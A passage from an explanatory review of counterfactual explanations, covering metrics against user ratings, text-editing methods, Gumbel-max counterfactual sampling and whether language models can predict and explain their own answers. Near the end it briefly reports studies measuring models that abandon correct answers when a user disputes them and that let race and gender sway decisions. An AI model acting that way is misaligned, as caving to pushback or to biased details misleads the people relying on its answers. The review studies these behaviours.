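The most direct comparison between ratings and formulas comes from *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*. 167 people rated 85 valid counterfactuals from three models. The models predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, how obese a person was, and whether someone had heart disease. About 24 people rated each counterfactual on five questions, including whether it was plausible and whether it was satisfying, and the study averaged the answers into an overall quality score.

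The researchers then calculated seven metrics for each counterfactual, including proximity, sparsity, distance from the training data, the oracle score and the trust score. The trust score measures how much closer the counterfactual is to training cases with its new label than to cases with any other label, not how much people trust it.

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with overall quality, at 0.307, which accounts for only about 9% of the variation. The correlations for the other six metrics were all between −0.1 and 0.1.

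The pattern varied by topic. For mushrooms, people's ratings correlated negatively (−0.38 to −0.64) with several metrics, including the number of changes and the distance from the original. For obesity, most correlations were positive, and for heart disease there was no clear pattern. The study concludes that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive explanations for obesity.

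These conclusions may be the wrong way round. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so a low number was a good rating. The paper never mentions reversing the scale, and its average ratings suggest that nobody did. Understandability has the lowest average, 1.87, which makes it the best-rated quality on the original scale, as it was in Domnich and colleagues' survey. If the scale had been reversed, understandability would be the worst-rated quality, and people would have found the explanations more satisfying than understandable.

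If the correlations also used the original scale, people preferred more and larger changes for mushrooms, and counterfactuals with higher trust scores got worse ratings. The researchers may have reversed the scores only for the correlations, so the direction is uncertain. Either way, most metrics are still poor substitutes for ratings, and the relationship between metrics and ratings still differs between subjects.

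Combining the metrics hardly helped. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with several kinds of prediction model and tested each on counterfactuals that were not in its training data. On average, every kind of model did worse than guessing the average rating each time. For satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, the best reported result accounted for 33% of the variation, but it was the best of 127 attempts. Using more than three or four metrics made predictions worse.

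This is only weak evidence that the metrics contain no useful information, because there were just 25 or 30 counterfactuals per subject, and a prediction model can easily mistake chance patterns in so little data for real ones. The researchers calculated that the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation within one subject only if it was at least 0.5. Participants also agreed little with each other, which limits how well any formula could predict their ratings. All the counterfactuals came from a single method, so they may have varied less than a set drawn from competing methods would. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a close match between the metrics and people's ratings than against a modest one.

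### Should the formulas agree with people's ratings?

One could defend the metrics by arguing that they measure fidelity to the model, which people can't judge by looking at an explanation. This is right for validity, because checking it requires running the model on the changed input, however highly people rate the explanation.

People can rate an accurate explanation poorly. When Celar and Byrne reversed their app's decisions, the explanations correctly described what the app did, but people who knew something about alcohol found them unhelpful. People may also give low ratings to explanations that reveal bias, such as the ones that changed the law students' race. Domnich and colleagues included counterfactuals that changed a person's gender or age as examples of poor fairness.

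But this defence doesn't extend to proximity or sparsity. All valid counterfactuals are equally faithful to the model, so there must be another reason to prefer a closer one, and the one usually given is its effect on people. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, cites 25 papers for the requirement that changes be minimal and says the requirement is meant to make counterfactuals "understandable and believable". Testing whether smaller changes have that effect requires experiments with people. The defence also can't explain the mismatch in the study of 85 counterfactuals, since all of them were valid.

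A model's outputs may be arbitrary far from its training data. This is a good reason for the plausibility criterion to exclude unrealistic inputs, whatever people think of them, but not to prefer the more typical of two realistic inputs.

Benchmarks often leave these assumptions untested. In July 2026, Furman and colleagues still evaluated methods on validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility, and wrote that this ensures "high-quality, actionable, and realistic explanations". None of these four criteria measures whether a particular person could make the change.

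Ratings are not the right standard for everything either, because they can differ from how well people perform, as they did in Warren and colleagues' experiment and in both of Kuhl and colleagues' experiments. A person's opinion is most informative about things she knows better than the lender does, such as which changes she could make.

*An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) offers a questionnaire for assessing actionability. Its ratings matched the choices of a separate group of people who compared explanations in pairs, so it seems to measure something that people broadly agree on. But both groups only gave opinions, so the match doesn't show that anyone who received the explanations could carry out the changes.

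## What counts as a good counterfactual for a model that reads and writes text?

The criteria for good counterfactuals still apply to models that process text, but most of these criteria need new definitions. A loan application has a fixed list of features, and a feature such as debt can change by a measurable amount. Texts vary in length and have no such list, and there is no obvious number for how far "terrible" is from "great".

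A sequence model takes its input as a series of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A classifier then gives each possible label a probability, such as 0.95 for "negative review", while a language model gives one to every token that could come next. To write a text, a program uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the series and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end.

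### How far apart are two texts?

The simplest measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. Dividing it by the length of the original gives the normalised edit distance:

$$d_{\text{edit}}(x, x') = \frac{\text{edits}(x, x')}{|x|}$$

Here $|x|$ is the number of words in the original text. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) divides by the length of the longer text instead, so the result never exceeds 1.

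Suppose a classifier labels "The film was slow and the ending was terrible" as negative. Replacing "terrible" with "great", deleting it, and inserting "not" before it all have the same edit distance of 0.11, or one edit in nine words. The replacement gives a grammatical sentence with a mixed verdict, while the deletion leaves the sentence unfinished. The insertion is also grammatical, but "not terrible" is much fainter praise than "great". Counting characters instead of words doesn't help, because it only makes the insertion count as a smaller edit than the deletion.

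Edit distance also measures sparsity. A debt can change by £500 or £50,000, but a word either changes or stays the same, so the number of changes is nearly the same as their total size.

Embedding similarity is an attempt to measure closeness in meaning. A neural network called an encoder turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

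$$\text{sim}(x, x') = \frac{e(x) \cdot e(x')}{\lVert e(x) \rVert \, \lVert e(x') \rVert}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. But a higher value isn't always better, because turning a negative review into a positive one has to change its meaning.

How much has to change also depends on the task. Kalyvas and colleagues asked language models to edit texts so that their own labels would change. For film reviews, swapping a few words of opinion was often enough. For natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) supports another (the hypothesis), the edits often had to change the people, the actions or the relations between them.

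Finding the closest counterfactual is also harder. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, our nine-word review has about 450,000 versions with one word replaced and 90 billion with two. Gradient-based search doesn't work directly because it changes the input gradually, and "terrible" can't be changed gradually into "great". In practice, a "minimal" edit is the smallest one the method found, and a smaller one may exist.

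### Fluency

A plausible text is one that somebody might have written, so researchers mostly measure plausibility as fluency. Because words depend on each other, a fluent edit often has to change several words to change one idea. Changing the number of dogs in "A dog is" to three gives "Three dogs are", which replaces all three words. Changing only "A" would be a smaller edit, but a classifier's response to "Three dog is" may reveal little about how it handles normal writing. Adversarial examples pose the same problem for images.

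The usual measure of fluency is perplexity. A language model gives each of the text's $n$ tokens a probability based on the tokens before it, and the formula combines them:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left( -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}) \right)$$

If a model assigns every token a probability of 1/40, the perplexity is 40. Text with lower perplexity is more predictable but not always better, since clichés are predictable too.

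### Two early methods

MiCE, a method from Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, trains one neural network, the editor, to change the output of another. It works as follows:

1. Find the words that most affect the classifier's score for a label, using the gradient of that score.
2. Hide 20% to 55% of the words, starting with the most influential, and train the editor to fill the gaps when it is given the label and the remaining text.
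3. To explain a new case, hide its most influential words and give the editor the desired label instead of the actual one.
4. Sample 15 ways to fill the gaps, and use a binary search to find how few words it is enough to hide.
5. If no version gets the desired label, keep the three most promising and repeat, for up to three rounds.

In one example, a model read a letter and answered that Ann would travel to Linda's home "by train". To change the answer to "on foot", MiCE replaced a promise to meet Ann "at the train station" with one to meet her "at your home on foot". It also changed "our town is small" to "our house is small", which may not have affected the answer.

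MiCE's edits were valid for all the film reviews in the test, 99% of the newsgroup posts and 92% of the reading-comprehension questions. The average normalised edit distances were 0.17, 0.26 and 0.33. Hiding random words instead of influential ones raised the distance for film reviews to 0.26. Even a distance of 0.17 means roughly 40 changes in a typical review of about 230 tokens, and a person would have to work out which of them mattered.

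Polyjuice (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) generates the edits first and applies the classifier afterwards. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, on about 186,000 pairs of similar sentences, each labelled with a code for the kind of change, such as "negation", "insert" or "delete". A user supplies a sentence and can also choose a code and mark where the change should go. The program then drops any edit to which GPT-2 assigns a much lower probability than the original. In tests on three kinds of text, people judged that native speakers had probably written 76% to 86% of the edited sentences.

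*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that these edits explain a particular classifier only after someone selects the ones that change its output. The codes make it easy to get a diverse set of edits, but nothing directs the search towards the words the classifier uses.

### Editing with instructions

Researchers now mostly generate counterfactuals by prompting a general-purpose language model instead of training a special editor. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) adds a loop. The language model edits the text, and the classifier labels the result. If the result doesn't get the target label, the language model tries again with feedback, which can be the classifier's confidence, a list of influential words or a written critique. The loop stops at the first success, because further rounds can undo a valid edit.

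The table compares iFlip, using all three kinds of feedback, with three earlier methods. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the edits, and the classifiers were versions of BERT, a much older and smaller model. Each cell gives validity, then embedding similarity.

| Method | Film reviews | News topics | Inference (premise edited) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGG | 0.89 / 0.87 | 0.53 / 0.69 | 0.31 / 0.85 |
| FIZLE | 0.92 / 0.87 | 0.42 / **0.71** | 0.40 / **0.90** |
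| Causal What-Ifs | 0.92 / 0.79 | 0.64 / 0.46 | 0.37 / 0.82 |
| iFlip | **1.00** / **0.90** | **0.98** / 0.46 | **0.59** / 0.86 |

The problem is nearly solved for film reviews, but four in ten edits still failed on the inference task. For news topics, iFlip's high validity came with large changes to the text, perhaps because turning an article about politics into one about sport takes a lot of rewriting. Some of iFlip's advantage must come from making several attempts and checking each one, whereas CGG and FIZLE make only one. The validity measure is also lenient for every method, because it counts any change of label. An edit meant to turn a politics story into a sports story counts as a success even if the classifier labels it business.

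Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, tested edits in six languages. On the inference task, 51% of Llama 3.3 70B's English edits were valid, compared with 34% of its Swahili edits. The Swahili edits were closer to the originals, apparently because the model had changed too little, so high similarity can be a sign of failure. The most common error across languages was copying the original text. Writing the edit in English and translating it usually raised validity, but the results were less fluent and, on average, 15% less similar to the original.

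Hindi edits had the lowest perplexity with every editor. Llama's topic edits, for example, had a perplexity of 4.4 in Hindi and 52.8 in English. This probably has more to do with how the measuring model splits Hindi into tokens than with the quality of the writing. Perplexities are only comparable within one language and one measuring model.

### The model's label and the correct label

An edit can change the label that a classifier gives, the label that a careful reader would give, or both. For the review "The film was terrible", there are four possibilities:

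| | Classifier's label changes | Classifier's label stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct label changes** ("terrible" becomes "great") | The classifier responds to the opinion. | The classifier misses a change of opinion. |
| **Correct label stays the same** ("film" becomes "movie") | The classifier depends on something irrelevant. | The classifier rightly ignores the change. |

A counterfactual explanation only has to change the classifier's label, so it can come from either cell in the first column. Explanations from the bottom row are often more useful because they expose a fault. But a language model told to make a review positive will normally write positive words, which changes the correct label too, and it may never try "movie". Methods that give the editor the words that influence the classifier, such as MiCE and iFlip, are more likely to find such faults.

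Edits that leave the classifier's label unchanged can also be informative. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a classifier calls "It is great for kids" positive, and a feature-importance method marks "great" and "kids" as important. But the classifier also calls "It is scary for kids" and "It is great for no one" positive. A search for valid counterfactuals would discard both of these edited sentences.

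Testing whether a classifier is right requires edits that change the correct label, and people have to supply that label. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) calls a group of similar texts with known correct labels a contrast set, and counts a model as consistent only if it gets every text in the set right. Wu and colleagues built such sets from Polyjuice's edits. The best sentiment classifier they tried correctly labeled 93.8% of the original texts and 84.9% of the edited ones, but it got both versions right only 76.1% of the time. For natural language inference, accuracy fell from 91.6% on the original texts to 72.3% on the edited ones, and the classifier got both right only 56.4% of the time.

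*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) reports an even larger fall. A model trained on 500,000 inference examples scored 90.4% on the original texts but 54.3% after people had revised the premises. This may be because a model could get many of the original answers right without using the premise. A different model given only the hypotheses still scored 69%.

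### Changing a concept

People often want to know how an idea, rather than a particular word, affects a model's output. A restaurant owner might ask how much a classifier's star rating depends on what a review says about the food. No single word carries that opinion. Comparing reviews that praise the food with reviews that criticise it would also mix the effects of food and service, because good food and good service tend to go together in real reviews.

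Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues dealt with this in *CEBaB* (2022) by paying people to write the missing reviews. They started with 2,299 real reviews and asked people to edit each one as if the food, service, noise or ambiance had been different and everything else had been the same. The resulting collection has 15,089 texts. Five people checked each edit, and five people rated each text from one to five stars.

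One simplified example is the four-star restaurant review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter". If the food had been bad, the review would become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", with two stars. The writer had to put "excellent" before "decor" because the word originally described both the lobster and the decor. Only replacing "excellent" with "terrible" would have criticised the decor too.

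With such pairs, the effect of a concept on a classifier is a simple subtraction:

$$\text{effect} = f(x_{C = c'}) - f(x_{C = c})$$

Here $C$ is the concept, such as food, $c$ and $c'$ are its original and new values, and $f$ gives the classifier's probability for each star rating. Abraham and colleagues tested how well existing explanation methods could estimate these effects without seeing the edited reviews. Most could not beat a simple baseline, which found another real review with the desired combination of opinions and used the classifier's output on that review.

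The pairs resemble Pearl's counterfactuals because the writer keeps the diner and the rest of the evening fixed. But the writer has to guess at that background. If the lobster had really been terrible, the diner might have been less forgiving about the waiter, and an edited review can't show whether that is true.

### When the output is random

Validity is easy to check when the output is a label. But a language model usually samples its tokens from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can give a different answer each time. If someone changes a word in the prompt and gets a different answer, the edit may not have caused the difference.

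One solution is to define a behaviour, run each version of the prompt many times, and compare how often the behaviour occurs. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, did this with 30 responses per prompt. The model Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 responses, but in only 1 when they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

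Smaller differences can arise by chance. If the true rate is 50% for both prompts, the difference between two samples of 30 has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues therefore counted an edit as having an effect if the rate moved by at least 50 points and as having none if it moved by at most 15, and they left out the cases in between. The decision boundary is now a matter of degree, and researchers have to choose where to draw it. They also have to decide what counts as the behaviour, which is easy for a wrong number but harder for a rude tone.

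### Keeping the randomness fixed

Rates describe what a model tends to do, so they can't show how one particular response would have changed, such as how a story would have gone if the captain had been called Maeve instead of Lyra. Running the model again with the new name doesn't show this either, because the random choices change too.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, separate the two by treating the random choices as background variables in a structural causal model. At each step, the program draws a random number $u_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability $p_v$, and picks the token with the highest total:

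$$t = \arg\max_{v} \; (\log p_v + u_v)$$

In the Gumbel-max method, the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, so each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model gave it. To get a counterfactual, one edits the text, has the model recompute the probabilities, and reuses the original random numbers.

Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the random numbers are 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B. The table shows which token is sampled with the original prompt and after each of two edits to it.

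| Prompt | Probabilities (A, B) | Total for A | Total for B | Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6, 0.4 | −0.51 + 0.2 = −0.31 | −0.92 + 0.5 = −0.42 | A |
| First edit | 0.7, 0.3 | −0.36 + 0.2 = −0.16 | −1.20 + 0.5 = −0.70 | A |
| Second edit | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.69 + 0.2 = −0.49 | −0.69 + 0.5 = −0.19 | B |

The first edit makes A more likely, so the random numbers that produced A the first time will always produce A again. New random numbers would produce B 30% of the time. The second edit makes A less likely, and B then replaces it in one case out of six if the original numbers are reused, compared with half the time with new numbers. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) proves the general rule, called counterfactual stability, that another token can replace the original one only if its probability has risen relative to the original's.

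Chatzi and colleagues tried this on a story by Llama 3 8B in which Captain Lyra finds treasure and loses everything. They gave the model its own first sentence with the name changed to Maeve. With the same random numbers, the second sentence matched the original, but the story diverged in the third and ended with the captain reunited with her lost love. With new random numbers, it diverged after a few words. They also had the model invent census records and then switched each person's sex. The invented men and women had the same median income, so comparing the two groups would not have shown that most men's incomes would have stayed the same or fallen if they had been women, and most women's would have stayed the same or risen if they had been men.

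Chatzi and colleagues get the random numbers by saving the state of the random number generator while the model writes. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, instead start from a finished text and infer random numbers that could have produced it, which is Pearl's abduction step. Many sets of numbers fit the same text, so one text can have many counterfactuals. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies this method to student writing. It changes the target score in the prompt and reuses the random numbers behind a piece of work to produce a similar piece of different quality.

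The Gumbel-max method assumes that the program really picks tokens this way, an assumption that comparing rates doesn't need. Suppose a program instead draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks A if the number is below 0.6. After the first edit, it picks A if the number is above 0.3. It gives A the right probability both times, but if it picked A originally, it would now switch to B half the time, whereas the Gumbel-max method never would. This program is artificial, but Chatzi and colleagues note that a standard way of sampling also lacks counterfactual stability. No amount of data on a model's outputs can settle which counterfactual is correct. The Gumbel-max counterfactual is a fact about the program if the program did use that method, but otherwise it depends on a choice by the researcher.

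Reusing the random numbers can also preserve the option number but not the meaning of the choice. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a model meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If the bear were a lion and option 2 were to confront it, reusing the numbers would favour option 2 again, although the first choice was cautious and the second would be reckless. The paper's method instead labels each action by its meaning, such as "cautious", and keeps that label fixed. In the paper's tests, this preserved the meaning of the original action better than reusing the numbers. But a person or another language model has to choose the labels, and different labels can give a different counterfactual.

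### Changing the model's internal state

Researchers can also change a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, instead of the text itself. This shows what part an internal state plays in producing the output, which may help an engineer, but unlike editing a prompt, it doesn't show a user how the model would respond to different wording. It can also put the model into a state that no text would produce. Changing only one thing is difficult too. Ravfogel and colleagues steered some models' activations and edited other models' weights, then used the Gumbel-max method to see what else changed. They found side effects even in continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences. After an edit meant to make a model place the Louvre in Rome, 45% of the counterfactual sentences still placed it in Paris, and one that mentioned Rome also changed the museum's founder to Pope Hadrian.

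## Can language models give counterfactual explanations of their own answers?

A language model can explain its own answers as well as edit texts for other models, because a user can simply ask it what would have changed its answer. A self-explanation is an explanation of a language model's output that the same model writes. If a bank used a language model to judge loan applications, the refused applicant could ask what she would have needed, and the model might reply, "With a debt of £5,000 I would have approved you." Anyone with access to the model can test this claim in three steps:

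1. The model answers a question about an input.
2. The tester asks it to change the input so that it would have given a different, specified answer.
3. The tester gives the model the changed input in a fresh context, which is a new conversation without the original answer or the request.

The self-explanation is valid if the model gives the specified answer in the last step.

In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) ran this test on seven models and six datasets. In one example, a Llama model correctly worked out that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. When they asked it to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, it raised the starting weight from 2 pounds to 3. The right answer to the revised problem is 22, and in a fresh context the model answered 26.

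### Why the context has to be fresh

If the earlier conversation is still in the context, the model can copy the target answer from it. On school maths problems, Mistral Small 24B gave the target answer to none of its revised problems in a fresh context, but to 86% of them when the earlier conversation was included. For Gemma 2 27B, the figures were 6% and 85%. But on sentences from film reviews, including the earlier conversation lowered a DeepSeek reasoning model's rate from 92% to 54%, perhaps because the model stuck to its original answer.

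Telling a model to disregard the conversation doesn't solve the problem. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave GPT-4.1 decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. They measured each answer as the log odds of "yes" over "no". Including race and gender moved the answers by 3.85 on average. They then put a version without these details into the same conversation and told the model to imagine it had never seen the original. Its answers differed by 7.25 from those it gave in a fresh context, almost twice the difference with no instruction.

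### How close are the edits to the decision boundary?

A model can easily produce a valid self-explanation by changing much of the input. To judge whether it changed too much, we need to know the smallest change that would have worked, but nobody can check every possible text to find it. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using three small datasets that contain every combination of their features. The income data has 1,920 imaginary people, one for each pairing of 80 ages with 24 levels of education. The house data has 1,600 houses that differ in area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and the heart data has 1,936 patients who differ in age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol.

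A template turned each row into a short written description, and the model chose between two answers, such as an income above or below $50,000. With an answer for every row, Mayne and colleagues knew the model's whole decision boundary and could look up the minimal counterfactual for each case. The test compares the model only with itself, so its answers didn't have to be right about real incomes.

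They measured distance as the average change per feature, with each change divided by the feature's full range:

$$d(x, x') = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{range}_k}$$

Here $p$ is the number of features. A distance of 1 goes from one extreme of the data to the other. The excess distance is how much further the model's edit $x'$ goes than the minimal counterfactual $x_{\min}$:

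$$\text{excess distance} = d(x, x') - d(x, x_{\min})$$

Suppose a model predicts that a 30-year-old with a high-school diploma earns less than $50,000, and the closest person it predicts to earn more than that is a 30-year-old with a bachelor's degree. The two differ by 5 steps out of a possible 23 on the education scale, so the distance is (0 + 5/23) / 2, or about 0.11. If the model instead suggests a 45-year-old with a master's degree as its counterfactual, the distance is (15/79 + 6/23) / 2, or about 0.23, and the excess distance is 0.12.

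Mayne and colleagues tested Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. In one prompt, they asked for any change that would produce the other answer. In another, they asked for the smallest such change and explained how to calculate the distance. The table shows averages over the seven models. Excess distance is calculated only for valid edits, while the last column is a share of all cases.

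| Data | Request | Validity | Excess distance | Exact minimum found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Any change | 97% | 0.13 | 8.5% |
| Income | Smallest change | 36% | 0.02 | 18.1% |
| House prices | Any change | 96% | 0.36 | under 0.1% |
| House prices | Smallest change | 20% | 0.03 | 12.4% |
| Heart disease | Any change | 98% | 0.36 | under 0.1% |
| Heart disease | Smallest change | 27% | 0.02 | 14.4% |

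When any change was acceptable, the models often suggested extreme ones. To bring a house above $1.5 million, o3 suggested the largest house in the data (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors) in 46% of cases. This counterfactual is valid, but it reveals almost nothing about the point at which o3's answer changes.

When asked for the smallest change, the models erred in the opposite direction, and most of their edits no longer reached the boundary. Across all the data, the share of edits that were exactly minimal rose only from 2.9% to 14.9%, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset. Just over half of the valid edits were exactly minimal, but Mayne and colleagues explain that the models made tiny edits almost everywhere, and these worked only where the original case was already next to the boundary.

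For someone who relies on the explanation, an invalid edit is worse than a valid but excessive one, because it makes the explanation false.

Mayne and colleagues still found the trade-off between validity and minimality when they made the models' outputs more random. For Llama 3.3 70B, they also found it with three other distance measures and with 20 rewordings of each prompt.

### What limits the models?

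Most of the invalid edits do not seem to result from an unstable decision boundary. Mayne and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B the income question in 50 different wordings and sampled its answers randomly. The answers varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the invalid edits remained invalid under all 50 wordings.

Another possible explanation is that the models can't work out which of two edits is smaller. To check this, the researchers gave each model a house and asked which of four others was closest to it. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The three reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were right in 99% to 100% of cases, and the other four in 58% to 72%. But skill at this task didn't carry over to the explanations. When asked for the smallest change on the income data, the two DeepSeek models had the lowest validity, at about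 10%.

Mayne and colleagues read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning texts about house prices and found no explicit attempt at self-prediction, which means working out how the model itself would answer a different input. The model reasoned about what makes houses expensive in general instead of how it would value them. They then gave it a six-step plan in which it had to propose an edit, predict its own answer, adjust the edit and repeat this for at least five candidates. The model followed the plan, but many of its predictions about its own answers were wrong. Validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the average excess distance grew from 0.025 to 0.033.

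Mayne and colleagues suggest that this is expected given how developers train language models. Training a model to predict text rewards knowledge of the world, but the usual later training doesn't reward the model for predicting its own answers in another conversation.

### Do larger models do better?

Kalyvas and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about size. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights, on film reviews and natural language inference. The larger models produced valid counterfactuals far more often. Averaged over three prompts, validity on film reviews rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and validity on inference rose from 51% for the smallest Qwen model to 94% for the largest. Overall, each doubling in size was associated with a rise in validity of about 12 percentage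 points.

That rate can't continue, since a model at 90% would pass 100% with the next doubling. The gains had already shrunk among the larger models. With the basic prompt, Llama's validity on film reviews was 44% at 3 billion weights, 80% at 8 billion and 82% at 70 billion. On inference, Llama still improved from 65% at 8 billion to 87% at 70 billion.

In both datasets, human annotators had marked the words that justified the correct label. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured what share of each model's edits fell on those words. On film reviews, the share rose from 0.33 for the smallest Llama model to 0.50 for the largest, and from 0.30 to 0.59 for Qwen.

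They interpret this as evidence that larger models can find the reasons for their own decisions, but the score can't show that. The marked words are people's reasons for the correct label, and the model's decision may depend on something else. If a classifier depended on the unmarked word "film", an edit that revealed this would score zero.

One prompt tested by Kalyvas and colleagues asked the model to list the words behind its answer before editing them. Of the three prompts, it gave the best overlap with human evidence in 15 of 20 settings, and the edits closest to the original in 15 of 20. But they report that it also lowered validity. That holds fairly well against a prompt that kept the model's original answer in the conversation while it wrote the edit. Against the basic prompt, listing the words first gave higher validity in 11 of the 20 settings. The clearest losses were in the three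 largest Qwen models, where it lowered validity compared with either alternative on both tasks.

Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance. When asked for the smallest change, o3 and the much weaker Gemma 2 27B both gave valid counterfactuals 50% of the time on the income data. On house prices, however, o3 led with 40%, compared with 21% for the next best model.

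The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Most of Kalyvas and colleagues' gains came from models smaller than any that Mayne and colleagues tested. The film-review task is also easier to pass without self-knowledge, because a model that can write a convincingly positive review will usually classify it as positive later, wherever its decision boundary lies. The basic prompt referred to "the classifier" without identifying it as the model itself.

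Most importantly, only Mayne and colleagues could find the smallest edit that would change the model's answer. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text remained. With the basic prompt, Qwen 2.5 72B changed about 22% of a film review on average, and nobody knows whether 2% would have been enough. Its edits may have overshot the boundary, as o3's houses did. The evidence therefore supports the claim that larger models are better at writing an edit that works, but not that they are better at finding the boundary.

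Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' results fit this view. Their main results include 18 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model from the same developer. The larger model gave valid counterfactuals more often in 12 of these and the smaller one in 5, although the paper says smaller models tended to do better. Validity depended more on the task than on model size. Most models gave valid counterfactuals for over 80% of film-review sentences, but none did so for more than 13% of maths problems, where an edit can also fail because the model gets the arithmetic wrong.

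Edits to free text are also imperfect evidence because a model's answer could change for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Plausible to Actionable* that text written by a model may contain hidden patterns that affect the same model's answer. Tiny changes in punctuation can also change an answer. Mayne and colleagues largely avoided these problems because their models chose only the values and a fixed template supplied the words.

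### Self-prediction in newer models

The newest model in these three studies, o3, dates from April 2025. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tests 2026 models on self-prediction, though not on self-generated counterfactuals. It covers Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and six smaller models. For each exam subject, Blandfort and Pawar measured, for example, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disputes it. They then asked the model to predict these rates.

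When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. Seeing the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But when the same models answered the same question about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28, so asking about the model itself added nothing. The 2026 models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at identifying their own tendencies. DeepSeek-R1 similarly reasoned about houses in general when asked about its own answers. Some self-explanations may still be useful even if models predict their own behaviour poorly. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that explanations in ordinary prose help people predict a model's behaviour.

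### Training models to explain themselves

Training might make models better at giving counterfactual explanations of their own answers. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) tested this on two older models, Tulu-2 7B and 13B, in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*. They hid each word of a text in turn to find the one that most affected the model's answer, then had a model replace it with a word that suited the next most likely answer. Training on 50,000 of these one-word edits improved validity in five of six settings. The larger model's validity rose from 30% to 60% on the sentiment of tweets and from 5% to 42% on news topics, but fell from 24% to 19% on inference.

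Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the easier task of predicting whether a given edit to the prompt would change their behaviour. Both models, Qwen3-8B and the far larger Qwen3.5-397B, improved substantially, even on kinds of prompt absent from the training data. After training, they were about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the same conversations.

A model could improve in this way without introspection. A model has privileged access if it can use information about itself that an outside observer lacks. To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an earlier study by Binder and colleagues in which trained models did predict themselves better than other models could.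 But in the tests the 2026 paper examined, a simple linear classifier that used only the input matched the model's performance, which also gives reason to doubt privileged access.

Some evidence suggests a closer link between behaviour and explanation. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to state how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint such as "Hint: A". The training examples described the model's original behaviour, which training slightly changed. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time, although no training example had described it. This happened only when training also kept the model's behaviour close to the original; otherwise, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

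In these last experiments, someone other than the model chose the edits. To find a minimal counterfactual, a model would have to predict its own answers accurately for many candidate edits close to its decision boundary, where prediction is hardest.

### Letting the model run the test

A model can find out how it would answer a different prompt by sending that prompt to a copy of itself. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 to estimate its decision as if it didn't know the person's race and gender, its estimates were 9.24 away from the answers it gave when those details were left out, further than with any other instruction. They then gave it a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy and returns the reply. If the prompt leaves out race and gender, the reply is the decision the model was trying to estimate.

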